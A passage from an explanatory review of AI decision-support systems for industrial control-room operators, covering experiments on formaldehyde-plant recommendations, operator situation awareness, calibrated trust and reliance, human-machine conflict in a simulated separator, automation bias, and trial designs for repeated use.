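This method can only find faults drawn in the diagram. For the tank, these are a failed controller and a failed nitrogen supply. A flow meter that wrongly read low could produce the same conflict, and the program might then report one of those two faults when neither was present.

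After reaching a finding, the program projects the tank's condition minute by minute for ten minutes under each setting the operator could choose. Using the decision rule from the section on risk estimates, it weights each possible accident's cost by its probability and selects the setting with the best expected result. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose the chance of losing the tank within ten minutes is 30% in automatic mode, 10% with a manual flow below 4, and 1% with a manual flow between 4 and 7. If any loss of the tank costs $1 million, the expected losses are $300,000, $100,000 and $10,000, so the program recommends a manual flow between 4 and 7.

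The diagram works with ranges because finer divisions would make its probability tables too large to compute in time. A second program therefore turns the range into a single number. The researchers trained this program by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and penalised it whenever the process strayed from its target. In the first test scenario, the diagram recommends switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program narrows this to 5.6. That is more than the 4 needed to hold the pressure steady, presumably because the tank must also regain lost pressure.

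Nobody can easily inspect how a learned controller produces a number, so the system uses the controller's value only if it lies inside the diagram's range. If the controller had proposed 9, the operator would have seen the range "4 to 7" instead. This is a simple and sensible check against wildly wrong values, but it doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the range would then be wrong too.

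A suggestion box shows the operator the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps. The operator presses a button to acknowledge them and then makes the change by hand.

### When the first recommendation fails

In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply has failed, but the readings at first look the same as for a failed controller, so the program reports a failed controller. When it checks again after ten seconds, the flow still doesn't match its target, so it changes the finding to a failed supply and recommends the backup. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the program also recommends slowing the methanol pump, which slows the growth of the gas space and therefore the fall in pressure.

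In the third scenario, a temperature controller fails in another part of the plant, the heat-recovery section. The system recommends adjusting a cooling-water flow by hand, which doesn't work. The next instruction is to call the supervisor, who sends a field operator. Until the repair is done, the control-room operator has to deal with an alarm flood while repeatedly adjusting the temperature of the reactor's cooling water to keep the reactor from overheating.

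Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged it infeasible to model the whole plant, so they built a smaller diagram for the third scenario alone. The experiments therefore tested the system only on faults its designers had prepared it for. A real plant can have thousands of faults. The researchers acknowledge that building a diagram of an entire process from physical equations would take a long time, and that a simpler diagram would give vaguer advice.

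### Faster reactions and similar outcomes

The 48 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked without recommendations and 25 worked with them. Both groups had written procedures on screen, so the only difference was the suggestion box. The performance figures cover 21 people from each group.

Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switches the relevant controller to manual. Response time continues until the participant's last adjustment of the nitrogen valve in the first scenario, and until the switch to the backup supply in the second. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

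| Scenario | Measure | Without recommendations | With recommendations | Probability from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Failed pressure controller | Reaction | 276 s | 107 s | 0.00 |
| | Response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2. Failed nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 s | 63 s | 0.00 |
| | Response | 361 s | 155 s | 0.00 |
| 3. Failed temperature controller | Reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| | Response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

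In the first two scenarios, people with recommendations took their first action about three minutes sooner than people without them. This is a large gain, but it may not come from the recommendations. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, point out that the suggestion box gives the cause of a predicted failure even before the alarm. The other group had no early warning. The experiment didn't include a third group that received the finding early but no recommended action, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

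Reaction times also varied widely around the averages. In the first scenario, the standard deviation with recommendations was 131 seconds, larger than the average. Some people must have acted almost at once while others took several minutes.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also rated participants by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm, with the fastest quarter rated "optimal", the next quarter "good" and everyone else "poor". Because these ratings are relative, about half of the participants are rated poor even if every tank survives. The group with recommendations did better on this scale in the first two scenarios and no better in the third.

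Abbas and colleagues compared the plant's final outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to air in the tank to a shutdown or an overheated reactor. They describe the two groups as nearly the same. This is disappointing, because the purpose of acting sooner is to avoid the worse outcomes. Most likely, the faults in the tank developed slowly enough for people without recommendations to catch up.

Participants with recommendations also chose more accurate settings, as measured by how close each setting was to the middle of the range in the written procedure. Somebody who copies a suggested number will usually land closer to that middle than somebody who picks a value from the range, so this measure is weak evidence about judgement.

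### Why the advantage faded in the hardest scenario

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that such a system is best used when operators lack the time to work through the normal procedures. Their results give this limited support. The third scenario had the most alarms and the most to do, but it was the only one in which none of the differences in the table were statistically significant.

Abbas and colleagues found that in this scenario the supported group's accuracy fell and its perceived workload rose. In their plot, the cooling temperature recommended by the learned controller rises and falls in waves, changing constantly and abruptly. A controller wired to the valve can follow these changes, but a person has to read the number, find the right screen, enter the value and return to the suggestion box, by which time the number may have changed. The researchers say future versions should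 account for this human delay.

Participants also all completed the scenarios in the same order, so by the third they were more practised and more tired. Those effects can't be separated from the effect of the fault's difficulty.

### Workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in their abstract that the system can reduce workload, but overall scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which participants filled in after each scenario, did not differ significantly between the groups. Nor did ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or participants' own performance. Only frustration was significantly lower with recommendations (p = 0.02).

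Even this result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested seven scores. If the system had no effect on any of them and the scores were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. The frustration finding is plausible, since searching a list of procedures while the pressure drops is annoying, but it needs to be replicated.

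The other evidence for a lower workload came from smartwatches. Participants who received recommendations had a somewhat lower heart rate, but the two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.09, and only 31 people had usable readings. Abbas and colleagues report that the same group had higher skin temperature and more electrical activity in the skin, which researchers usually take as signs of greater arousal. Together, the questionnaire and smartwatch results do not establish that recommendations made the job easier.

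### What the awareness scores mean

Two papers on the same experiment have abstracts that disagree about situation awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that it may decrease with support, while Abbas and colleagues report that it increased. But in their results and discussion, Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness in the supported group, so their abstract and conclusion don't match their data.

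The researchers measured awareness in two ways. The first was SART, the situation awareness rating technique, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Its score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Understanding covers how much good information the participant felt they had and how familiar the situation was. Demand covers how unstable, variable and complex it seemed. Supply covers alertness, concentration, divided attention and spare mental capacity. Someone who rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 18 scores 21. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of the ten items. A known weakness of such questionnaires is that people who have missed something important don't know they missed it.

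The second method was SPAM, the situation present assessment method, in which a researcher asks questions while the task is running. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report asking three questions per scenario, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, without pausing the simulator. Researchers scored each spoken answer from 1, for very low awareness, to 5, for high awareness. The supported group scored significantly lower overall, which indicates poorer awareness.

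But the two groups did not answer the same questions:

| What the question tests | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of these two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI decision support system about? |
| Understanding | Why is the low-pressure alarm active, and what do you intend to do? | What has the AI suggested, and do you see what to do and the reason for it? |
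| Projection | Now that you have done this, what will change in the system, and why? | The same question |

(The wording is shortened.)

The first question was about the plant for one group and about the software for the other, so a difference in scores could just mean that one version was harder to answer well. The second question has the same problem, and the groups' scores on it did not differ significantly.

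The third question is the fairest comparison because Amazu and colleagues list the same wording for everyone. The supported group scored significantly lower on it, meaning that people who had followed a recommendation were worse at saying what their action would do to the plant. This is fairly good evidence of a real loss of understanding, although the researchers who scored the answers knew which group each person was in. The supported group had also often acted minutes earlier, so some may have had to recall a step that the others had just taken.

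Eye tracking showed that people with a suggestion box looked at it more than at the written procedures. Their eyes rested longer on each point and made smaller, slower movements, and their pupils were narrower. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as more focused attention on a less demanding task, but elsewhere in the paper they treat the eye data as a possible sign of reduced awareness. The measurements fit both readings, since someone who looks at a suggestion box for a long time may be thinking hard about it or copying it.

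Within the supported group, those who acknowledged the recommendations more often had higher SPAM scores. This may not show that following advice improves awareness, because two of this group's three questions were about the advice itself. People who had read the suggestion box carefully would answer those better, however well they understood the tank.

### Whether anyone tested wrong advice

Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute the lower SPAM scores to over-reliance. Testing for over-reliance requires giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it, which this experiment did not do. The closest it came was the mistaken first finding in the second scenario, which the program corrected after ten seconds, and the cooling-water adjustment that failed in the third.

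Abbas and colleagues treat the learned controller's advice as "ideally optimal" and count a participant's distance from it as error. This is reasonable for faults the designers chose and modelled, but if the advice were wrong, an operator who rightly ignored it would still be scored as making an error.

Suppose the program had blamed the nitrogen supply in one run when the real fault was a stuck flow meter, and had recommended a higher flow into a tank that already had enough nitrogen. A participant who watched the pressure could have caught the error. The experiment doesn't show how many would have, and that number matters more for running a plant than the three minutes saved when the advice is right.

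### Two nuclear systems

In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested a system that helps nuclear operators identify which written procedure applies to an abnormal event. According to a summary by Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students took part after training and a qualification test. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%, improved decision accuracy by 18%, and lowered mental workload.

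Kang and Lee's 2022 emergency guidance system monitors the plant, identifies present and hidden risks, and shows the operator only the most relevant tasks. Abbas and colleagues report that it reduced tasks by 95% in simulated emergencies. That figure measures the reduction in work, and an operator with fewer tasks could still make the wrong decision on the most important one. Kang and Lee call for more rigorous checks of the system's effectiveness.

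Hsieh's system finds the right procedure and the operator works through it, including the steps that explain what is wrong, whereas the formaldehyde system replaces most of the procedure with a short list of actions. If the loss of situation awareness comes from skipping the explanatory steps, Hsieh's system should avoid some of it. The two nuclear studies can't show whether it does, because neither measured situation awareness, according to Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

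Both nuclear systems rely on fixed rules. Mietkiewicz and colleagues use probabilities instead, mainly because they consider fixed rules hard to apply when the situation is uncertain. The advantage of probabilities remains theoretical until someone compares the two approaches on a fault that neither set of designers anticipated.

### Paper, screen and AI procedures

The 48 participants belonged to a larger experiment with 92 people in four groups of 23. Amazu and colleagues gave each group a different combination of tools. The plant had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones that the researchers added as a nuisance. Three groups saw the alarms coloured by low, medium or high priority, while the first group saw every alarm in white.

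After each scenario, participants rated how much the procedures had helped them, from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| Group | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, no alarm priorities | 4.14 | 4.05 | 3.62 |
| Paper procedures, alarm priorities | 4.33 | 4.57 | 3.48 |
| Screen procedures, alarm priorities | 4.23 | 4.15 | 3.32 |
| Screen procedures, alarm priorities, AI | 4.26 | 3.98 | 3.10 |

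Most of these differences are too small to mean much. In the second scenario, the people with paper procedures and alarm priorities gave significantly higher ratings than those with paper alone or with AI. Ratings for paper and screen procedures never differed significantly. The paper booklet had a table of contents and yellow tabs for each part of the plant, so it may have been easier to use than the thick binders in many control rooms. Not everyone with AI used the screen procedures, which makes that group's ratings harder to interpret.

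The first two groups offer the cleanest comparison because they differed only in whether alarms had priorities. The first group, which had no priorities, rated the help it got in telling important alarms apart at 2.2 to 2.8, while the other groups mostly rated it above 4. This gap is to be expected, since the first group was rating a feature it didn't have.

The participants' behaviour is more informative. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group without priorities took longer to react and respond than the others. Its members opened more screens than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. Some chose an alarm by trial and error, followed its procedure, and turned to the right alarm only after that failed. Every written procedure in this plant starts from a particular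 alarm, so an alarm's colour can affect which action an operator takes.

### Predicting a failed response from plant records

Some of the same researchers have asked whether software could detect that an operator is in trouble. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) wanted to do this without eye trackers or caps that measure brain activity, which operators may find too intrusive for daily work. Control systems already record when an operator switches a controller to manual, opens a procedure or a schematic, and silences or acknowledges an alarm, but plants rarely analyse these records.

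The researchers took such measures from all 92 participants, and some of the measures predicted whether a participant would deal with the alarm correctly. To find the useful ones, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted combination of measures into a probability of success, and added or dropped measures step by step. They then put the selected measures into a Bayesian network, which represents how the measures depend on each other and can still give an estimate when some are missing.

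Operator behaviour is harder to use live than to analyse afterwards. Reaction time, for example, is unknown until the operator has reacted, and the operator who most needs help may be one who hasn't touched anything for four minutes. In the first scenario, response time depends on the last adjustment, which can't be identified until the scenario ends. A live system would have to work with what the operator has done so far and interpret ambiguous behaviour, such as opening six screens, which could mean the operator is checking carefully or is lost.

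Abbas and colleagues tried a second-by-second version with a hidden Markov model, which sorts a stream of data into a few underlying states. They fed it process readings, alarms and operator actions. In the third scenario, one of the model's three states appeared only for participants who later failed, often well before the failure. The researchers report an accuracy of 95.8%, which is consistent with 46 correct results out of 48.

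The figure probably overstates how well the method would work for a new operator, because the researchers identified the state that meant failure by comparing the states with the people who had failed. They leave a live trial with further participants to future work. The section on handover discusses their suggestion that such a prediction could prompt the software to take over.

### Two sets of instructions on one screen

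The lessons paper also reports that many people who had both AI recommendations and written procedures preferred the procedures. Some turned to the recommendations only when they realised they didn't have time to follow a procedure properly. Others tried to follow both at once and came to believe that the two conflicted. This hurt their performance, and they often stopped using the AI.

The design makes such confusion likely. A written procedure starts with troubleshooting, moves on to control actions and finishes with checks. The AI's version gives only the necessary actions. An operator on the first step of the procedure might read "check the nitrogen flow" while the suggestion box beside it shows "switch to manual and set 5.6". Both instructions can be right, but they belong to different stages of the job, and the screen doesn't indicate this.

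Amazu and colleagues also recorded simpler mistakes. Several people didn't notice a recommendation at first, which may partly explain why reaction times varied so widely. Some skipped a crucial step and failed to fix the fault. Others forgot to press the acknowledgement button or didn't call the supervisor. One person shut down the plant while trying to close a window, because the "close" and "emergency shutdown" buttons were both blue.

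In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest. The instruction was clear and correct, but dozens of other alarms were arriving and every participant kept responding to some of them. A recommendation in a box at the corner of the screen has to compete with the same alarms for operators' attention.

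## Why operators trust the advice too much or too little

The formaldehyde experiments showed signs of both too little and too much reliance on the AI's recommendations. Both can happen with the same system because people differ in how much they trust it.

Trust is an attitude in which an operator expects a decision-support system to help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right in a given situation. If a system is right 98% of the time about worn bearings and 60% of the time about faulty sensors, an operator with calibrated trust believes it much more readily about bearings.

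### Trust and behaviour

Trust doesn't determine what an operator does. Operators may follow a recommendation they distrust because there is no time to check it, or wait on one they trust because the batch in the reactor can't tolerate a change. Studies of AI advice usually use "reliance" to mean following the advice. This is a wider use of the word than in the alarms section, where it meant staying at ease while a detector is silent.

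*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations and AI advice, lists misuse (relying on a system too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) as examples of inappropriate reliance. According to the review, the right amount of reliance depends on how accurate the person and the machine each are. An operator who diagnoses pump faults correctly 95% of the time has less reason than a trainee to defer to a system that is right 90% of the time.

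To observe this behaviour, researchers often ask people to decide first, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes:

| First decision | AI's advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

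If the operator and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. This makes it hard to judge from plant records how much operators rely on the advice. A log may show that an operator accepted 95% of recommendations, but not how many of those actions the operator would have taken anyway.

### How much scepticism costs

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a bearing is worn, the accuracy of the operator and the system together is

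joint accuracy = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *o*

Here *a* is the share of advice that is right, *f* is the share of right advice that the operator follows, and *o* is the share of wrong advice that the operator overrules. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one. An operator with several actions to choose from could reject a bad recommendation and choose another bad action, so joint accuracy would be lower.

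Suppose the system is right 90% of the time:

| | Accepts everything | Trusting operator | Sceptical operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Right advice overruled, per 100 recommendations | 0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Wrong advice followed, per 100 recommendations | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Joint accuracy | 90% | 91.5% | 84.5% |

The sceptical operator catches more of the system's mistakes than the trusting operator but is less accurate overall, even compared with someone who accepts every recommendation. This is because right recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. To be more accurate than the system, an operator has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. The trusting operator is twelve times as likely, overruling 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones.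 The sceptical operator is only about five times as likely, at 80% and 15%. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be above 99, so it is very hard for a person to improve on a very accurate system.

The sceptical operator does better than the trusting one only if the system is right less than two-thirds of the time, or if following wrong advice is much worse than overruling right advice. In the table, the sceptic follows wrong advice two fewer times but overrules right advice nine more times. At 90% accuracy, scepticism is therefore better only if following wrong advice is more than four and a half times as bad as overruling right advice. That is plausible if the wrong advice is to keep a reactor running without cooling.

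Telling operators to be more sceptical usually lowers *f* but raises *o*. It is better to help them tell right advice from wrong, as the heat maps did for the Siemens workers.

How often people follow advice overall is a poor measure of this ability. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if they overrule exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they overrule only right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who always follow a highly accurate system may perform well merely by complying, without relying on it appropriately.

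*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In one of its three studies, showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. People who saw explanations written by a language model agreed often with correct predictions but recovered least often from wrong ones. Those who saw the AI's stated probabilities recovered most often, but these differences were not statistically significant.

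### Why operators rarely learn when the advice is wrong

Operators would need to see the system succeed and fail many times to learn these distinctions from experience. Suppose serious upsets happen twice a year and each operator is on duty for a fifth of them. An operator then sees one every two and a half years. If the system's advice is right in 90% of upsets, the operator sees wrong advice in one about once in 25 years. Over a 30-year career with twelve upsets, the operator has a 28% chance of never seeing wrong advice in any of them.

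Laboratory studies compress this experience into far less time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) used sequences of 30 problems, and in some settings the AI was right 71% of the time, so a participant would see about nine wrong recommendations. The operator in the example would take more than 200 years to see that many during serious upsets.

Operators get far more practice with routine findings than with advice during upsets, which can lead them to trust the system too much in an upset. If a system is right about 98% of the time on 500 routine findings a year, but only 60% of the time on the few occasions it gives advice in upsets, its average for the year is still about 98%. An operator who expects that accuracy during an upset will trust the advice far too much.

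Outcomes can also mislead operators about how much to trust the advice. When an operator follows an unnecessary recommendation to switch pumps, the plant usually keeps running, so the advice seems to have worked. An operator who ignores a correct warning may see a pump seize an hour later and remember it for years.

Operators may give too much weight to their early experience with a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical and led them to rely on it too little later. Two operators could therefore trust the same system very differently because only one happened to be on duty when it made its early mistakes.

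After a model update, an operator's past experience is a less reliable guide to the model's accuracy. If upsets occur at random and the supplier updates the model every year, an operator has about a two in three chance of seeing no serious upset with any given version. The supplier can run each new version on recordings of old upsets and give operators the results. Operators at the Swedish paper mill considered such a record of past accuracy essential. The record would still need to separate upsets from routine work, and the plant may have few recorded upsets.

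Simulator training can include wrong advice, but trainees may then misjudge how often the advice is wrong in practice. If it is wrong in a third of the exercises, they may conclude that it is wrong a third of the time in the plant. Trainers can tell them the real rate if it is known.

### When the operator and the machine disagree

Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), classifies disagreements between people and machines by where they begin. In an observation conflict, the person and the machine have different readings, for example because a level sensor doesn't match a gauge on the tank. In an interpretation conflict, they draw different conclusions about the situation. In an action conflict, they try to do different things, such as opening and closing the same valve. Most research on trust instead treats disagreement as a choice between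 accepting and rejecting advice.

One type can lead to another. If sand on a level sensor makes it read high, the controller closes the inlet as if the vessel were filling. The operator reads the gauge, concludes that the level is falling, and opens the inlet. According to *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), the AI observes precisely and interprets by programmed logic, while the human observes less precisely but understands the situation more fully.

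An action conflict can occur only if the machine can act and has at least as much authority as the operator. Software that only gives advice can cause the other two types of conflict, but the operator can decline to follow the advice.

Wen tested the idea on a simulated vessel that separates oil from gas. The vessel is 1 metre tall and should hold oil to a depth of 0.5 metres. A pressure-based level sensor feeds the controller, and the operator reads a separate gauge tube. Three faults occur in turn:

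| Fault | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sand makes the sensor read high while the gauge is normal | Operator flushes the sensor | Reading returns to normal 300 seconds after the alarm |
| Sensor and gauge both show a falling level but differ widely | Controller opens the valve, operator resists and later resets the sensor | Level returns to normal 400 seconds after the alarm |
| Sensor shows a rising level and the gauge a falling one | Controller closes the valve while the operator opens it | Valve breaks and the vessel overflows 460 seconds after the alarm |

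Wen measures an observation conflict by subtracting the person's reading from the sensor's. A conflict begins when the difference exceeds one standard deviation of the normal fluctuation, here 1 centimetre. The conflict is diverging if the difference then grows and converging if it shrinks. Wen measures an action conflict the same way, using the difference between the two valve settings. Operators could use this part of the method directly, since a growing gap between two readings is a good reason to check both instruments.

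The risk score is harder to justify. Wen converts the size of the difference into a conflict probability between 0 and 1, using the bell curve of normal fluctuations. The severity score comes from that probability:

severity = 1 − (1 − probability)^(1/10)

The risk is the product of the two. In the third fault, it was 0.09 thirty seconds before the alarm, when the readings differed by about 2 centimetres. It rose to 0.50 at the alarm, when they differed by about 4 centimetres, and to 0.77 twenty seconds later.

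This score does not measure consequences. The same disagreement gets the same severity whether the vessel contains water or naphtha, so the score just measures disagreement on a different scale. Wen also concludes from the score's rapid rise that the operator had too little time to respond effectively. But the vessel overflowed more than seven minutes after the alarm, and the operator in the second fault solved a similar problem in less time by resetting the sensor.

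Interpretation conflicts are harder to measure because no sensor can record what an operator has concluded. Wen assigns probabilities to the interpretations that the AI and the person might reach, then uses cross-entropy to calculate how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. At the start of a simulated logic error, the distance was 0.000023, about 0.006% of the maximum possible value of 0.36. Wen's method converted this distance into a conflict probability of 0.62 and a risk of 1.52, three times the threshold for action.

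Wen calculates the probability by dividing the distance by its maximum and taking the twentieth root. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of twenty, which Wen made for the example without fitting it to past incidents or operators' behavior. With a fifth root, the same distance would give a probability of about 0.14.

Wen also applied conflict scores to a simulated chemical reactor under cyberattack, to help operators distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault. In one attack, the conflict probability passed 0.5 after 57 seconds, and Wen suggests that operators consider a possible attack from that point. But a badly stuck valve could produce an equally large conflict, so the operator would need other evidence before disconnecting the network.

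Wen resolves conflicts mainly by removing their cause, for example by flushing, recalibrating or replacing the sensor, or restoring its power. Once operators have confirmed a sensor fault, they should clearly have priority and be able to switch to manual control. This rule is sensible, but it settles only disagreements in which the operator has already shown that the machine is wrong.

Wen and Khan returned to the problem in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (2024), which adapts the ways people resolve conflicts with each other to AI, adds a mathematical model for choosing a strategy, and again applies both to a two-phase separator. The earlier thesis lists five strategies: avoiding, competing, compromising, accommodating and collaborating. Some work poorly for controlling a valve. For example, if the level is really falling and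 the operator is right to open the valve to 80%, a compromise with the controller's 20% may only slow the fall.

In the thesis's tests, a simple proportional controller stood in for the operator, and no people took part. The controller moves the valve further the more the level strays from its target. Unlike a person, it can't hesitate, call a colleague or remember that the sensor clogged last winter. Wen recommends empirical studies in several industries.

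*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists more practical responses in an air traffic control example. A controller can accept the AI's recommendation, override it, modify it, or ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff to verify it. If the risk is severe, the controller can temporarily disable that AI function and return to manual procedures, or escalate to technical support. For the separator, verification might mean sending a field operator to read the gauge while the inlet stays where it is. That would have been a better response to the third fault than competing for control of the valve.

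### Automation bias in plants and elsewhere

Automation bias means following a system's output despite evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two usual forms. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an operator ignores a grinding pump because the software reports no fault. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction, as when an operator shuts down a healthy pump on the software's advice, despite normal readings and a reassuring report from the field.

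There is little industrial evidence. In the Halden trial, operators detected problems less well with the reactor start-up agent than without it, which is consistent with errors of omission. The trial doesn't establish whether their extra trust in the automation was calibrated. That would require comparing their trust when the agent was right with their trust when it was wrong. The formaldehyde experiments did not test automation bias because they included no lasting wrong advice.

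Accidents are hard to use as evidence because several things usually go wrong at once. Wen cites the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England as an example of overreliance on automation, but doesn't say what contrary evidence the operators had. Plant accidents also happen when people trust a machine too little, as when the operator in Cochran's example overrode the interlocks.

Kahn and colleagues' clearest cases come from outside process plants. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried a baseline of trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. Control room operators could similarly trust a weak fault predictor too much if a plant adds it to a screen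 that already has a very good one.

The same report traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. One of its examples is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. People trusted the system despite substantial evidence that its figures were wrong. A plant could encourage the same habit by requiring operators to write a justification when they overrule a recommendation but letting them accept one with a single click. Training operators to question recommendations would do little to offset that rule during a night shift.

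A plant might not notice automation bias, because the bias can raise joint accuracy. Suppose operators agree with 80% of a system's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and the system is right 90% of the time. Joint accuracy is 74%. If habit raises their agreement to 95%, joint accuracy rises to 86%, even though operators now catch only 5% of the system's mistakes instead of 20%.

### What trust questionnaires measure

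In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) reviewed research on AI decision support for control rooms. Of the 25 recent papers they analysed in depth, 12 addressed trust, usually through questionnaires and interviews. They conclude that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously. Only three papers addressed trust, situation awareness and explainability together, and two of them came from the formaldehyde experiments, whose participants were mostly students.

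The trust item that Mancuso and colleagues quote from one of those papers is just "Level of trust for the AI suggestion". A rating of 4 out of 5 might be an average over the whole session, so an operator who trusted the good advice and doubted the bad could give the same rating as one who noticed no difference, although only the first has calibrated trust.

Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, measured the trust of experienced operators from a car manufacturer's press line with the Jian Trust Scale, a 12-item questionnaire. The operators worked at a simulated control panel that used a month of sensor data from a large hydraulic press, including pressure, oil temperature and vibration. One interface showed only warnings and error codes, while the other also showed causes, cues about the system's confidence, and recommended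 actions. Each operator handled four anomalies with each interface.

Apak reports that operators' trust varied more with the bare warnings and was more balanced with the fuller interface, and that they worked harder to make sense of the bare warnings. Testing experienced operators rather than students is an advantage, but there were only three, and the paper gives no trust scores, response times or accuracy figures. Its table comparing manual, AI-supported and explainable operation is conceptual and contains no measurements.

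A larger study with the same design would also be limited. The operators saw the same anomalies with both interfaces, so they may have remembered the answers the second time. The fuller interface added several features at once, and any of them could have changed how operators felt. The paper also describes no case in which the system was wrong, so Apak can report that trust was steadier, but not that it was better calibrated.

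In a better test, operators would give their own judgement first, then see a mix of right and wrong advice, and researchers would record whether they changed their minds. Operators could still rate their trust after each case, so that researchers could check whether trust fell when the system was wrong and whether lower trust led operators to overrule it.

### How trust changes with repeated use

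Even a well-designed test lasting one afternoon measures only how people respond to a new system. Wang and Baiocchi, statisticians at Stanford, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a longer trial could measure. Suppose a plant randomly assigns operators to different periods with a decision-support system and tests them all after six months:

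| Operator's history | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the system | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time today | 88% |
| Has had it for six months | 84% |
| Had it for six months and loses it today | 74% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points, from 80% to 88%. The habituation effect is a loss of 4 points, from 88% for newcomers to 84% for operators used to the system. These two effects add up to the global effect, a gain of 4 points over never having the system. The skilling effect is a loss of 6 points, from 80% to 74%, which suggests that operators have lost some ability to manage on their own. A trial that tested only newcomers would measure only the 8-point gain.

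The four effects don't show what caused them. Habituation could be negative because operators have started to accept everything, or because false alarms have taught them to ignore everything. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. A plant would address the first problem by having operators practice catching errors, and the second by reducing false alarms.

Many trials randomly show or hide the advice for each decision, which can give misleading results when people form habits through repeated use. Suppose people agree with an algorithm 80% of the time when they first use it and 95% after long, constant use. If a trial shows the advice for only half of the decisions, they may never fully form the habit, and their agreement might settle near 88%. The trial would then underestimate how often people who see the advice every day will follow it, including when it is wrong.

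Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial instead. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and the rest either start or stop using it at different times. A trial with five test dates has ten groups, so it needs at least ten people, and a useful trial would need many more. Wang and Baiocchi tested the design mathematically and in simulations, so there are no results from real operators yet.

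A plant would struggle to meet two of the design's assumptions. The design requires the algorithm to stay the same throughout, but suppliers update their models. It also assumes that one person's access to the algorithm doesn't affect another person's decisions. In a control room, an operator without the system can look at a colleague's screen or ask what it recommends. Researchers could assign whole shift teams instead of individuals, but a plant with five teams would have too few for even the smallest version of the design.

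## Handing over control and open problems

An operator who has used a decision-support system for months may suddenly have to manage without it because a sensor fails or the plant moves outside the conditions the software was built for. The operator then has to take over control, often within minutes. Operators also hand over open problems to each other at shift changes, which happen twice a day in a plant with twelve-hour shifts. If a bearing takes three weeks to wear out, the problem will continue across about forty shifts. In both kinds of handover, the person taking over has to make decisions about a plant whose recent history they did not follow.

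### How control passes from a machine to an operator

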